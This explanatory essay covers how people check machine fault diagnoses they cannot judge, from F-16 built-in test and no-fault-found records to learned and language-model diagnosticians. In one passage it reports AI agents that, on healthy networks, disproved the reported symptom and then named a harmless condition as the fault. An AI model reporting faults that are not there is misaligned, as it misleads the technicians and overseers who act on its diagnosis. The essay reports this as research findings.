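# Human verification when the AI diagnoses and the human only executes

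## What it means for a machine to diagnose and a person to execute

When a machine diagnoses a fault in a piece of equipment, a person may still have to carry out the repair, often without being able to judge the diagnosis. Aircraft maintenance has worked this way for about half a century. Electronics inside the aircraft detect a fault and name the part to replace, and a technician replaces it. The technician is an executor, meaning the person who carries out the action a machine's diagnosis calls for. Aviation is unusually well documented because the removed part goes to a workshop, which tests it again and records the result. These records make it possible to count how often a part removed on a machine's diagnosis has no detectable fault.

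When an AI system diagnoses better than its users, they are in the technician's position. They can carry out its recommendations, but they cannot tell good ones from bad ones by following the reasoning. To catch its mistakes, they need another kind of check.

### From the alarm to the record

Suppose that the radar in an F-16 fighter develops a fault forty minutes into a flight. The fault is invented, but the equipment works as described in *Integrated Testing and Maintenance Technologies* (Denney, Partridge and Williams, 1983), a Boeing study for the US Air Force. The radar's built-in test, made up of circuits and software that compare the radar's signals with set limits, finds one signal outside them and identifies the faulty part. The result goes to the fire control computer, which gathers such reports from the aircraft's electronics and keeps two lists. The pilot's list holds only the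 faults that matter to the pilot, while the maintenance list holds every reported fault until its memory is full. An entry gives the subsystem, the severity, the number of the failed test, the time of the first occurrence, and a count of occurrences that stops at nine.

After landing, a technician reads the list from a cockpit panel. The test number identifies one line-replaceable unit, a boxed component that technicians swap whole on the aircraft and specialists repair elsewhere. The technician runs the built-in test again, and this time the radar passes. Maintenance crews call this result "cannot duplicate" because the reported fault does not reappear during checks on the aircraft. The technician could now sign off the complaint. But the pilot did see a warning, and Denney and colleagues noted a "de facto pressure" on crews to do something about such reports. So the technician replaces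 the unit with a spare, watches the radar pass again and releases the aircraft.

The removed unit goes to a workshop for its bench test, a test done away from the aircraft. *Aircraft Avionic System Maintenance Cannot Duplicate and Retest-OK Analytical Source Analysis* (Gemas, 1983), an Air Force master's thesis, describes the F-16's test station, which compares the unit's performance with preset limits and prints out any faults. The printout travels with the unit if it needs deeper repair. In this case the test finds no faults to print, so the result is "no fault found" (NFF), meaning that a unit removed as faulty has passed its bench test. Military records call this "retest OK".

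Last, the technician records the aircraft, the system and the action taken. If the workshop finds no defect, it enters a code for that and returns the unit to the shelf as a good spare. Someone has to match the two entries later to learn from them, and the entries are not always reliable. Gemas reviewed a year of data from three F-16 bases and found that some workshops had recorded no defect in units that had no record of being removed from an aircraft.

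Nobody in this chain has found out what was wrong with the radar. It may have been a false alarm, a fault indication that triggers maintenance when no fault exists, or the fault may have been in a cable or another unit. In any of these cases, the technician made a false removal, the removal of a healthy unit. But the unit may instead have an intermittent fault, a real fault that appears only under some conditions, such as heat or vibration, which the workshop test did not reproduce. In that case, the removal was correct and a faulty unit is now on the shelf as a spare. An NFF result therefore doesn't always mean a false removal, though it is often impossible to tell from the records whether the removal was false.

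Even people in the trade disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Denney and colleagues gave the example of a unit that malfunctions in heat beyond its specification. The manufacturer doesn't consider this a false alarm because the built-in test correctly reported a malfunction, but the operator does, because no repair will help when any other unit would behave the same way. If the heat had stayed within the specification, the same report would have indicated a weak part, and replacing it would have fixed the problem, yet the two cases look the same to a technician on cool ground.

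### The three places of repair

The unit in this example moved from one workplace to another, and each has its own name. The US Department of Defense's *Depot Maintenance Strategic Plan* (2007) distinguishes three levels of maintenance. Organizational maintenance is done on the aircraft itself, on the flight line, and includes swapping replaceable units. Intermediate maintenance is done off the aircraft, typically in a base workshop, where staff can open the unit and replace a component inside it. Depot maintenance covers everything beyond that, up to the overhaul of a whole aircraft. For an airline, the manufacturer or a specialist repair firm often does the depot's work. The Department of Defense's *DoD Maintenance of Military Materiel* (2024) groups the first two levels as "field level", while a Department of the Air Force policy directive (2024) keeps all three.

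The division also splits the evidence between locations. On the flight line, the technician has the whole aircraft, including its wiring and neighboring units, but little test equipment. The workshop has a proper test station but only the removed unit. By the time the unit reaches the depot, the aircraft it came from may have flown many times with a replacement installed.

In the early 1980s the Air Force was interested in dropping the middle level of maintenance for fighters, the workshop near the aircraft, because its testers were so expensive. Denney and colleagues warned that this would make accurate diagnosis even more important, since sending serviceable parts for repair costs more when there is no workshop nearby to screen them.

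### Why the armed forces built it this way

Gemas wrote that technology had outdistanced the technician's ability to cope with it. The manufacturer's pocket reference for the F-16 listed 157 ways in which the radar could fail, counting only simple failures with a single report. A technician with hand tools, a checklist and some electronics could no longer be expected to work out the cause of a failure from its symptoms. Engineers therefore moved much of the reasoning into the equipment. Built-in test and automatic workshop testers were meant to make maintenance more effective and, in Gemas's account, to permit the use of lower-skilled staff. A US military standard quoted in DSI's *Glossary of Testability Terms* similarly defines automatic test as detection and diagnosis "with a minimum of reliance on human intervention".

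The US Navy made the same choice. According to Nauta (1985), in *Alleviating Fleet Maintenance Problems Through Maintenance Training and Aiding Research*, it did so in the late 1960s, when built-in test looked like the solution to personnel and training problems, but the testing technology to support it did not yet exist. In 1973 the Navy went further and stopped having ships' crews repair electronic modules. Crews were instead to swap modules and send the failed ones to higher maintenance levels. Nauta pointed out that this could work only if the tests could trace a failure to one module and ships carried spare modules. Neither condition held. Crews removed so many modules with no detectable fault that they depleted the supply system.

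Nauta was more impressed by AEGIS, a shipboard combat system then entering service that was far more complex than its predecessor but simpler to maintain. After a test, a console displayed a code that directed the technician to instructions. If the test had isolated the fault to a single module, the instructions explained how to replace it. Otherwise, they explained how to narrow the fault down by hand within an ambiguity group, the set of possibly faulty parts that the test could not reduce any further. The diagnostic system relied on the system it was diagnosing, so it became less effective as that system degraded.

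According to Denney and colleagues, the F-16 contract required the aircraft's self-tests to detect 95 percent of all malfunctions, with 99 percent as a design goal. The tests together had to isolate at least 95 percent of the detected malfunctions to the failed unit, and false alarms could make up no more than 1 percent of all fault indications. Maintenance staff would troubleshoot whatever was left.

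It is worth working out what this would have meant on the flight line. Take 1,000 real faults in equipment that only just meets the terms:

- The tests detect 950 of them and miss 50.
- They trace about 902 of the 950 to the right unit (0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of all faults).
- The other 48 or so produce an indication but no correct single unit.
- False alarms, at their permitted maximum, add about 10 more indications.

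With about 960 indications, a technician who obeyed every one would replace the right unit in roughly 94 percent of cases. At that rate, obeying them is sensible, and few people on the flight line need to understand radar. The case for an executor who does not understand the system depends on figures like these. In service, the F-16's equipment fell well short of them, though the contractor and the Air Force disagreed about how far.

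Better automatic detection and isolation of faults would have been expensive. Denney and colleagues estimated that built-in test added 10 to 15 percent to the hardware when detection and isolation together reached up to 95 percent, and nearly 30 percent when they reached 98. People would still have to solve the faults that the automatic system could not, although they had been hired on the assumption that they would seldom need to reason about faults themselves.

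### What a human check can mean

"A human checks the diagnosis" can describe three quite different activities, and the executor has not lost all of them to the same degree.

One kind of check is judging the reasoning, which means looking at the evidence the machine used and deciding whether the conclusion follows. This takes access to the evidence and enough knowledge to interpret it. Denney and colleagues found that in most onboard test systems of the early 1980s, technicians either could not see the raw test results or could not interpret them, so they had nothing else to turn to when the automatic diagnosis failed. The executor has lost more of this kind of check than of any other, partly by design, since the systems were meant to spare technicians this work.

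A person who carries out a machine's diagnosis may still partly understand the equipment. *A Proposed Course for Avionics Technicians* (Duren, 1976), a RAND Corporation report, proposed teaching flight-line staff a "block diagram" understanding of the equipment in place of basic electronics. A technician with that training would know what each box does and what it passes to the next, without knowing the circuits inside. That is too little to reconstruct a diagnosis, but it might be enough to notice an implausible one.

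A person can also run an independent test by measuring the suspect part again with a different method. The technician in the example seemed to do this by repeating the built-in test, but the repeat used the same circuits and limits, so it would also have repeated any error in them. The only difference was that the aircraft was now on the ground, which made a real fault harder to find. The bench test comes much closer to independence, but somebody else performs it, and only after the executor has acted. It is also imperfect. Denney and colleagues noted that contractors often developed the onboard and workshop tests separately, with different conditions and pass limits. A unit can therefore fail one and pass the other without either test having malfunctioned.

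The executor can still do an outcome check, which tests whether the action solved the problem and requires no understanding of the diagnosis. If the pilot flies the same mission again and the radar works, that is evidence that the repair worked, whoever or whatever chose the unit. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because an intermittent fault can disappear for several flights on its own. A technician who only reruns the built-in test is relying on the machine again. A good outcome check has to recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared or wait long enough for them to return, and somebody has to connect a later complaint with the earlier repair.

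### Two opposite failures

An executor who cannot judge the reasoning can go wrong by acting on a wrong diagnosis or by ignoring a right one.

Acting on a wrong diagnosis can cause both of the errors Gemas distinguished, removing a good unit and failing to find the bad one. A healthy box goes to the workshop while the fault stays on the aircraft. People act on wrong diagnoses partly because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a fault report, despite other available evidence. For example, a technician may discount a pilot's complaint when the built-in test has reported nothing.

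The opposite failure begins with an override, the executor's decision not to act on the diagnosis or to act on a different one. An override may be right. But Denney and colleagues found enough unheeded fault reports on the F-16 to give them a name, "no trial". The reasons they listed included the technician's own judgment, lack of technical training and lack of confidence in the tests. Technicians who have often replaced units unnecessarily are understandably distrustful, and may therefore ignore a warning about a real fault.

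In 129 cases in Gemas's data, maintenance staff closed a complaint about one F-16 radar unit as "cannot duplicate" or "retest OK", and a repair followed later. About half of these repairs came on the same day or the next. Gemas concluded that half of all such closures were ineffective, but the figures don't support this, because the sample includes only closures that were followed by a repair, and some of those repairs may have dealt with a new fault. Still, so many repairs within a day suggest that a good number of the original complaints were real.

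If supervisors tell technicians to trust the built-in test more, the technicians will ignore fewer real faults but remove more healthy units from the aircraft. Telling them to trust it less will have the opposite effect. To reduce both failures at once, technicians need information that would look different if the diagnosis were wrong, and a technician who has only a test number doesn't have it.

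## How a diagnostic system blames a healthy part

Built-in test produces the test number on the technician's panel in four steps. It measures a signal, compares it with a limit, checks whether the deviation lasts, and identifies the replaceable unit responsible. An error in any step can send a healthy unit to the workshop, and so can a fault outside the units.

### From a measurement to a named unit

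Some built-in tests, like the F-16 radar's, use fixed limits. More elaborate systems calculate what healthy equipment would produce under the same conditions and test the difference between that value and the actual reading, called the residual. Readings contain noise even when nothing is wrong, so designers set the limits some distance from the expected value. That distance determines how often the test raises a false alarm and how often it misses a fault.

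Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, gives formulas for this trade-off. Suppose that healthy residuals follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, and that the test raises an alarm when a residual falls outside ±γ. The chance of a false alarm on one reading is 2Q(γ/σ), where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. If a fault shifts the residual by μ, the chance of detecting it on one reading is Q((γ − μ)/σ) + Q((γ + μ)/σ). For a fault that shifts the residual by three standard deviations, the formulas give these values:

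| Limit | False alarms per healthy reading | Detections per faulty reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 4.6% | 84% |
| 3σ | 0.27% | 50% |
| 4σ | 0.006% | 16% |

Moving the limit improves one column and worsens the other. To improve both, designers need a less noisy measurement or one that responds more strongly to the fault.

A diagnostic system need not treat a single out-of-limits reading as a fault. NASA's *False Alarm Mitigation Techniques*, a guide based on the Space Shuttle and Space Station programs, recommends reporting a failure only when the signal has been out of limits for a set time or several tests in a row have identified the same failure. Engineers call this a persistence filter.

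The last step, isolation, uses the test results to name a unit as the cause. Suppose three units sit in a row, each passing its signal to the next, with a test after each one. If the first unit fails, all three tests fail, because the bad signal travels down the line. If only the second and third tests fail, the second unit is the likely cause. Designers work out these patterns in advance with a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists the ways each part can fail and how each failure affects the rest of the system.

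Without a test after the first unit, a failure of the first would look the same as a failure of the second, and the two would form an ambiguity group. *A Rationale and Approach for Defining and Structuring Testability Requirements* (Klion, 1985), a US Air Force report, describes three ways to deal with such a group. Technicians can run further tests by hand, swap one unit at a time until the fault disappears, or, when a mission is urgent, replace the whole group and let the workshop find the bad unit. Replacing a whole group of three removes two healthy units even though the diagnosis was correct.

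More tests would make the groups smaller, but Klion warned that the cost generally becomes excessive if a complex system must automatically isolate much more than 90 percent of its failures to a single unit. One of the report's sample requirements is instead to isolate 90 percent of faults to at most three units. A system can meet that requirement and still cause many healthy units to be removed.

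### Why the diagnosis goes wrong

Some errors begin in the test equipment. Rosenthal and Wadell (1990) pointed out in *Predicting and eliminating built-in test false alarms* that noise or bias in the built-in measurement can cause a failed test just as a hardware fault can. A sensor that always reads slightly high uses up part of the tolerance before the signal has changed. Tight limits leave little room for such errors, or for healthy equipment that drifts with age or temperature. The test circuits can also break, which is why NASA advises making them at least as reliable as the hardware they test.

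A transient, such as a brief dip in supply voltage when a large load switches on, can push a healthy part's signal outside its limits. By the time the technician arrives, the voltage is normal again and the part passes its test. Ungar noted in *Causes and Costs of No Fault Found Events* that a momentary glitch is more likely to trigger maintenance when built-in test continuously monitors more electronics.

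Wiring faults can also make a diagnostic system blame a healthy part. If a connector between two boxes works loose, the second box receives no signal, just as if the first had stopped transmitting. A diagnostic table that lists only boxes will then identify a healthy one as faulty. NASA recommends putting most of the test inside each replaceable unit, so that a failed test points to that unit. This should reduce confusion between boxes, but a test inside a box cannot check the cable outside it, and NASA acknowledges that some testing of the whole system is still necessary.

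Designers also fail to anticipate some faults. An unforeseen fault may still push signals outside their limits, and the isolation logic will match the result to the nearest pattern it has. To prepare for this, Klion suggested that the contract either let engineers keep adding failure effects and modifying the diagnostics after the equipment entered service, or require schematics, test points and instruments for troubleshooting by hand. The second option works only if the organization still has people who can troubleshoot.

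Engineers can't easily know before equipment enters service how often its diagnostic system will identify the wrong part. Pliska, Jew and Angus studied ways to predict and verify the performance of built-in test at Hughes Aircraft for the Air Force in 1979. They concluded that analysts could estimate the share of false alarms in advance but could verify it only with field data. They found no way to predict the share of fault isolations that identify the wrong unit. Engineers could measure that share by inserting faults in a demonstration, but only for faults that somebody had thought to include.

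### Why most alarms can be false

A test with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if faults are rare. Suppose that a system develops a fault on 1 flight in 1,000. Its built-in test detects 95 percent of faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy flights. Over 100,000 flights:

- 100 flights have a fault, and the test detects 95 of them.
- 99,900 flights have no fault, and the test raises an alarm on 999 of them.
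- Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real.

If p is the share of flights with a fault, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate on healthy flights, the share of alarms that are real is dp / (dp + f(1 − p)). Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent raises this share to about 49 percent. Better detection hardly helps here, because at the original false-alarm rate only 9 percent of alarms would be real even if the test caught every fault.

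The F-16 contract also limited false alarms to 1 percent, but of fault indications rather than of flights. At this fault rate, that limit allows only about one false alarm in 100,000 flights. Klion warned that people often overlook this difference when they specify a false-alarm rate on its own, and recommended using the ratio of false alarms to real failures. In the example, the ratio is about 10 at the higher false-alarm rate and about 1 at the lower. Klion considered even a ratio of 1 a sign of "moderate to high" uncertainty about what an indication means.

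Even a well-engineered system can easily have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per flight if it monitors many signals. If 1,000 signals each cause a false alarm independently on 1 flight in 100,000, about 1 percent of flights will have at least one false alarm. With 5,000 such signals, the figure is nearly 5 percent. If real faults are no more frequent than before, only about 2 percent of alarms are real.

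Turyshev considered a more extreme case, a proposed data center in orbit with 100,000 monitored channels. Testing each channel once a second means 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit false alarms from noise to one every ten days, the chance of a false alarm on each test must be below about 1.2 in 100 billion, which puts the alarm limits almost 6.8 standard deviations from normal. The fault in the table above would then trigger an alarm on about one reading in 13,000. If the noise is independent from one second to the next, the alarm would take nearly four hours on average. Turyshev warned that such strict limits make slowly developing faults hard to detect, and proposed combining evidence over time, between sensors and across the fleet instead.

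### Four remedies and what they cost

In *Analysis of False Alarms During System Design* (1992), Simpson and Sheppard described four ways to reduce false alarms. They considered all four expensive, but much less so than putting a system into service with the problem unsolved.

The first remedy is better test science, which means sampling more often, modeling the equipment in more detail and taking more variables into account. For instance, a test that allows for air temperature will not report a fault just because the day is hot. Simpson and Sheppard mentioned no loss of detection from this, but it requires more software and perhaps more sensors, which can themselves fail.

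Widening the tolerances is simpler, but it makes the test miss more real faults. In the table above, raising the limit from two to three standard deviations cuts false alarms by a factor of 17 but lowers detection from 84 to 50 percent.

Repeat polling runs the same test several times and reports a fault only after, for example, "n or more indications within m time units". If a test with its limit at two standard deviations must fail three times in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent, the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.009 percent and the test detects the fault in 60 percent of three-reading runs. A single reading with the limit at four standard deviations has a similar false-alarm rate but detects only 16 percent of faults. Repetition therefore works much better than a wide limit when the noise is independent, but it does not help against a voltage dip that lasts for all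 three readings, and it discards an intermittent fault that lasts for only one. Simpson and Sheppard thought it better to identify transients as transients.

The fourth remedy is to check one test against another. In the earlier example, the system could run a second test with the same error rates and raise an alarm only when both tests fail. If the tests' errors are independent, the share of faults detected falls from 95 to about 90 percent, but false alarms fall from 1 percent of healthy flights to 0.01 percent. About 90 percent of alarms are then real, compared with 9 percent before.

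Errors in real tests are seldom fully independent. Two tests that share a sensor or power supply can both give wrong results when that part fails. NASA recommends a related technique, voting, in which at least three computers analyze the data and a majority must find the same failure. The Space Shuttle had five computers connected to the same 28 data channels. Voting protects against a faulty computer, but not against a misleading signal from a shared channel, because all five computers would receive it.

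Simpson and Sheppard proposed a measure called false-alarm tolerance, which is the share of all possible test pairings in which one test's result can confirm or contradict the other's. In the row of three units described earlier, the third test can check the first, because a real failure of the first unit would also spoil the signal at the third. If the first test fails and the third passes, the first result is suspect. The first test cannot check the third, because a fault in the last unit leaves the earlier signals intact. Later tests can check earlier ones but not the reverse, so half of the pairings allow a check. Simpson and Sheppard took this value, 0.5, as the ideal and advised careful analysis of any system below 0.1.

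Tolerance tends to fall as systems grow and as designers remove tests that seem redundant. Simpson and Sheppard therefore advised keeping some of these tests. They added that the tests help only if the diagnostic procedure uses them, which takes more testing. The measure reflects whether one test can check another, but not how accurate the tests are or whether they share a weakness.

### Diagnosis learned from data

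In the systems described so far, engineers chose the limits and specified which unit each pattern of failed tests points to. A learned system derives much of this from examples. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, built one for five sensors on a 12-litre truck engine. They trained models on healthy measurements to predict each sensor's reading from the others.

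A diagnostic system that predicts some sensor readings from others can blame a healthy sensor. If the intake-pressure sensor is wrong, the predictions for air flow and nitrogen oxides also go wrong, because they use pressure as an input. The largest mismatch between prediction and reading may then appear at a sensor that is working correctly. Dahiya and Gupta therefore replaced each suspect reading with an estimate and checked whether this improved the prediction for another sensor. A second model identified the type of fault, and a third determined whether the diagnosis was reliable enough to issue.

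They tested the system on 31,500 groups of readings with artificial faults, at engine speeds absent from the training data. It issued a diagnosis for 77.3 percent of the groups, and 92.1 percent of these diagnoses were correct. But accuracy depended heavily on the fault. Almost every diagnosis of added noise was correct, compared with 65.2 percent for readings capped at an upper limit and 63.1 percent for scaling errors, in which a sensor reads a fixed percentage too high or too low. When the air-flow sensor was off by 8 percent, all 103 of the system's diagnoses were wrong. A technician who knew only the overall figure would trust these diagnoses far too much.

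The 92.1 percent figure also leaves out healthy engines. The system issued a diagnosis for 6.7 percent of the groups with no fault. If only 1 group in 1,000 were faulty, as in the flight example, about 1 percent of its diagnoses would be correct. This estimate is rough because all the false diagnoses came from 2 of the 21 test runs, both of which withheld the same three engine speeds from training. The system could therefore work well for months and then fail repeatedly under conditions its training did not cover.

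Reducing false alarms can mean missing more faults. A second method of identifying the faulty sensor, which accounted for correlations between prediction errors, reduced the share of healthy groups that received a diagnosis to 0.2 percent. It also issued fewer diagnoses on faulty groups, and only 87.1 percent of those were correct. But if 1 group in 1,000 were faulty, about 21 percent of all its diagnoses would be correct, so it would mislead technicians less often than the first method despite its lower accuracy on faulty groups.

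Dahiya and Gupta also tested the system on three kinds of fault it had not learned, including stuck readings and simultaneous faults in two sensors. It gave these faults one of the five labels it had learned in 90.2 to 98.5 percent of cases. The model that was supposed to withhold doubtful diagnoses rarely did so. An ambiguity group at least shows the technician that several units could be faulty, but this system had no way to report that a fault was of a new kind.

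### Language models as diagnosticians

Language models can suggest a diagnosis from sensor summaries and manuals without being trained on the particular machine. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, data from a simulated chemical plant and a list of possible faults. They identified the fault in 64.7 percent of cases, while a simple statistical model trained on the plant's data reached 83.3 percent. When the language models also received the statistical model's diagnosis, their accuracy rose to 77.4 percent. They would have done better to adopt that diagnosis every time. Kim chose this statistical model because it made enough errors to study, so the comparison doesn't show the best that specialist models can do.

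The results are similar on other equipment. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six leading language models on data from industrial robots, and none scored above 50 percent on its structured questions after correcting for lucky guesses. Training on a specific task can help, but not reliably. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), the best two of four small models reached 81.6 percent on car sensor faults after such training, while another used one fault label far too often. The larger models weren't consistently better.

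McCabe, Lukens and Huang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?*, tested 12 language models on a simulated espresso machine with nine possible faults. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right on the first attempt in 61.1 percent of trials. The models often confused a broken heating element with a thermostat stuck in the off position, because both stop the boiler from heating. This resembles an ambiguity group, except that the models had a voltage reading that could have told the two faults apart. Wide variation in a model's first guesses was a useful warning sign. Such a model took an average of 4.9 attempts to find the fault, about the same as guessing at random and crossing off wrong answers, compared with 2.5 when the first guesses varied little.

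A technician would benefit more directly from a calibrated confidence figure, meaning that diagnoses given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (2025) describes a classifier that was overconfident until its developers rescaled its scores, after which confidence closely matched accuracy. Raising an alarm only above a high confidence threshold, such as 95 percent, reduces false alarms but misses more faults, so the paper is wrong to suggest that maintenance staff could avoid missed detections this way. Good calibration on known faults also doesn't guarantee good calibration on new ones.

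*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but that they did not adjust their confidence enough to the difficulty of the task. On one set of easy questions, the models reported 80.5 percent confidence and were right 92 percent of the time, while on other tasks, such as logical reasoning, they tended to be overconfident. The tests covered general tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to fault diagnosis.

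Poor evidence can lead a language model to blame a healthy part. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) examined the signals that an automatic filter flagged as abnormal and passed to a small language model to diagnose software failures. The filter flagged the memory-management logs of four servers in 82 to 87 percent of fault-free periods. When these logs appeared in the evidence for a real failure, the server that wrote them was the cause in only 8 to 15 percent of cases. Such signals made up most of the log evidence the model received.

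Most diagnostic tests assume that something is broken. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) also gave AI agents complaints about healthy computer networks. The three agents averaged 0.93 out of 1 on faults that were accurately reported to them, but on the healthy networks they still reported a fault in 11 to 24 percent of completed runs. In the logs, the agents correctly disproved the reported symptom, then kept looking until they found a harmless condition to name as the cause.

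The agent with the highest rate, SADE, had diagnostic playbooks and helper scripts that the others lacked. Claude Code, which used the same underlying model without these aids, had the lowest. Results were worse when the complaint named no device or address. Claude Code then reported a fault in 74 percent of its completed runs, and it reached no conclusion in about half of all runs. These agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5. Newer models may do better, but testing them only on broken equipment cannot show whether they still blame a healthy part when nothing is wrong.

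## What a no-fault-found result shows and what it hides

The bench test is a maintenance organization's main check on its own diagnoses. A unit that passes may still be faulty, but anyone who reads the records is likely to conclude that the diagnosis was wrong.

### What a pass can mean

Some intermittent faults do not appear on the bench because conditions there are milder than in service. *An Investigation of 'Cannot Duplicate' Failure* (Williams, Banner and colleagues, 1998) studied boards from the seat-back computers of the Boeing 777. The boards were put under harsh environmental stress, monitored by built-in test, and the highest temperature at which a board would work fell by up to 70 °C. A board that has lost that much margin could fail in a hot enclosure but still work in a cool workshop.

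Test stations can also miss a fault that appears during the test. *Reducing No Fault Found and Improving Operational Availability*, by Anderson, explains that conventional testers usually check one circuit at a time. If a tester divides its time equally among 1,000 circuits, it monitors each one for 0.1 percent of the test, so it will almost certainly miss a connection that opens once for a millisecond. This weakness is real, but Anderson, vice president of a company that sells a tester that monitors all circuits at once, overstated that tester's advantage. Monitoring nine circuits together gives nine times the coverage, as Anderson's table shows, but the company's formula squares the number of circuits and gives 81.

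Sometimes the fault is elsewhere on the aircraft. *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 2* (Khan, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes wiring bundles that rub against the aircraft's structure and are damaged internally with no outward sign. The connection may fail only under vibration, so checks on the ground find nothing and maintenance staff suspect the box at the end of the wire. The box then passes its bench test because it isn't faulty.

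A faulty unit can pass a bench test because of the tester's limits or calibration, which Ungar called a "false accept". This may have happened to a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The sensor, which measured the angle at which the air met the aircraft, was a refurbished replacement that an engineer had installed the day before the crash, after weeks of intermittent warnings. *Boeing 737 MAX*, a paper that disputes the official explanation, quotes the investigators' findings on both sensors. The original had a broken circuit that worked normally above about 60 °C but not below, so the engineer was right to remove it. The replacement was off by about 21 degrees, and the investigators concluded that the repair shop had miscalibrated it without noticing.

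The investigators found that this could have happened if the shop calibrated and tested the sensor with the same instrument in the wrong mode. Both of the sensor's internal channels could then have the same error, so they would agree with each other and the test would repeat the calibration mistake. *Boeing 737 MAX* objects that this showed only that the mistake was possible. The US Federal Aviation Administration revoked the shop's certificate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). A test on the aircraft after installation should also have caught the error, but FlightGlobal's *Lion 737 Max inquiry uncertain over swapped sensor* reported that investigators could not establish whether the engineer's test had been successful. The replacement did stop the original speed and altitude warnings, so checking only for those warnings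 would have suggested that the repair had worked.

A bench test is not automatically more reliable than the built-in test when the two disagree. *Evaluation of 'Built-in Test'* (2001), by Pecht, Dube and their four co-authors from the seat-back study, examined built-in test on a board from the 777's entertainment system. It reports that built-in test was useful for failures that occurred only in a particular operating environment, which a later test may be unable to reproduce. Built-in test can catch these failures because it is running when they happen. But it also missed some failures and sometimes pointed to the wrong cause, so neither test can be assumed correct when judging the other.

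Some British aerospace engineers think the name "no fault found" makes matters worse because it suggests there was nothing to find. Khan, Phillips and colleagues, in *No Fault Found events in maintenance engineering Part 1* (2014), suggested "fault not found" instead. A maker of construction vehicles told them that it had once tried "trouble not identified" but that the new name just confused people.

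### Faulty units among the passes

Suppose that technicians remove 100 units because of built-in test reports:

- 40 units are healthy, and all of them pass the bench test.
- 40 have hard faults, which are present all the time, and the bench test catches every one.
- 20 have intermittent faults, which the bench test catches one time in five, so 4 fail and 16 pass.

The workshop records 56 passes. A manager who counts each one as a false removal will get a false-removal rate of 56 percent, when the true rate is 40 percent. Of the 56 units that go back on the shelf, 16 (29 percent) are faulty. A pass is still useful evidence, because it lowers the chance that a unit is faulty from 60 percent to 29 percent, but it does not guarantee that the unit works.

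The number of passes alone does not show how many of them are wrong. If 56 of the 100 units were healthy and 44 had hard faults, 56 would pass, all correctly. If 30 units had hard faults and 70 had intermittent ones, 56 would again pass, but all of them would be faulty.

Repeating the test helps if each run has a new chance of provoking the fault. In the example, a unit would have to pass 11 times in a row before the chance that it was faulty fell below 5 percent. If the fault appears only in cold or vibration that the bench cannot produce, more runs will not help.

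A faulty unit that passes may go to another aircraft, fail there and return to the workshop, where it may pass again. Maintenance staff call it a "rogue unit" or a "bad actor". Suppose that, after each pass, technicians eventually remove 80 percent of the faulty units again but only 10 percent of the healthy ones, and that the bench test works as before:

| Bench tests passed | Healthy units | Faulty units | Share faulty |
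|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 29% |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 94% |

The more often a unit has been removed and then passed testing, the less its latest pass should reassure anyone. This assumes that units move between aircraft, because a healthy unit that always returned to the same aircraft with a bad cable would also accumulate removals and passes.

A workshop must track units by serial number to see that the same unit keeps passing its bench test. Gemas asked staff at three F-16 bases whether they limited how many times a radar unit could pass before they sent it to the depot for closer analysis. None did, though one base tracked serial numbers.

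### What the F-16 records showed

Gemas's thesis used records from the F-16 wings at the Hill, MacDill and Nellis bases, covering April 1981 to March 1982. It tested four hypotheses: that the rates of "cannot duplicate" and "retest OK" did not differ between wings, that "retest OK" rates did not differ between test stations, that aircraft did not differ from one another, and that the time from such a result to the next repair followed a particular statistical curve. Most of the analysis concerned one radar unit.

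"Cannot duplicate" made up between 45 and 49 percent of the flight-line entries for this unit at all three wings, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The workshop results differed much more, with the unit testing OK in 12 percent of the bench records at MacDill, 23 percent at Hill and 34 percent at Nellis. The figure for individual test stations ranged from 6.5 to 35 percent. The wings may have sent different mixes of units to their workshops, and Gemas suggested that the age of the aircraft and test equipment might matter. But MacDill's two stations also differed, at 18 and 6.5 percent, and staff said that the station with the higher figure had more maintenance and parts problems. Whether a unit passes may therefore depend partly on which station tests it. This is hard to check because more than 40 percent of the bench records did not identify the station.

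The number of no-fault-found results also varied between aircraft. If all 276 had been equally prone to them, about 46 should have had none during the year and about 10 should have had five or more. In fact, 120 had none and 36 had at least five. Gemas attributed the high counts to chance, but chance alone should have produced a more even spread. Some aircraft may have had wiring faults that made healthy units look bad, or may have flown more than others, which the analysis did not take into account.

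Gemas concluded that half of all "cannot duplicate" and "retest OK" closures were ineffective, but the calculation excluded closures that no repair followed. The thesis's counts for individual aircraft add up to 492 closures. A repair followed 129 of them (26 percent) during the study, and 65 (13 percent) by the next day. The 26 percent figure may be too low, because Gemas does not explain how consecutive closures before a single repair were counted.

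Coincidence probably explains few of the quick repairs. The flight-line records list 406 other maintenance actions on this radar unit, or about 1.5 per aircraft over the year. If these had been spread evenly, about 4 of the 492 closures would have been followed by such an action by the next day, but Gemas found 65. Actions probably cluster on troublesome aircraft, so 4 is too low an estimate, but 65 is still a large excess. A new fault is a much more plausible explanation for repairs made weeks or months later.

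The crew may have replaced a healthy unit under pressure to do something, so even a quick repair does not prove that the complaint was real. A complaint could also have been real even if no repair followed. The thesis gives good reason to distrust these closures, but no reliable figure for how many were wrong.

### Estimating how many passed units are faulty

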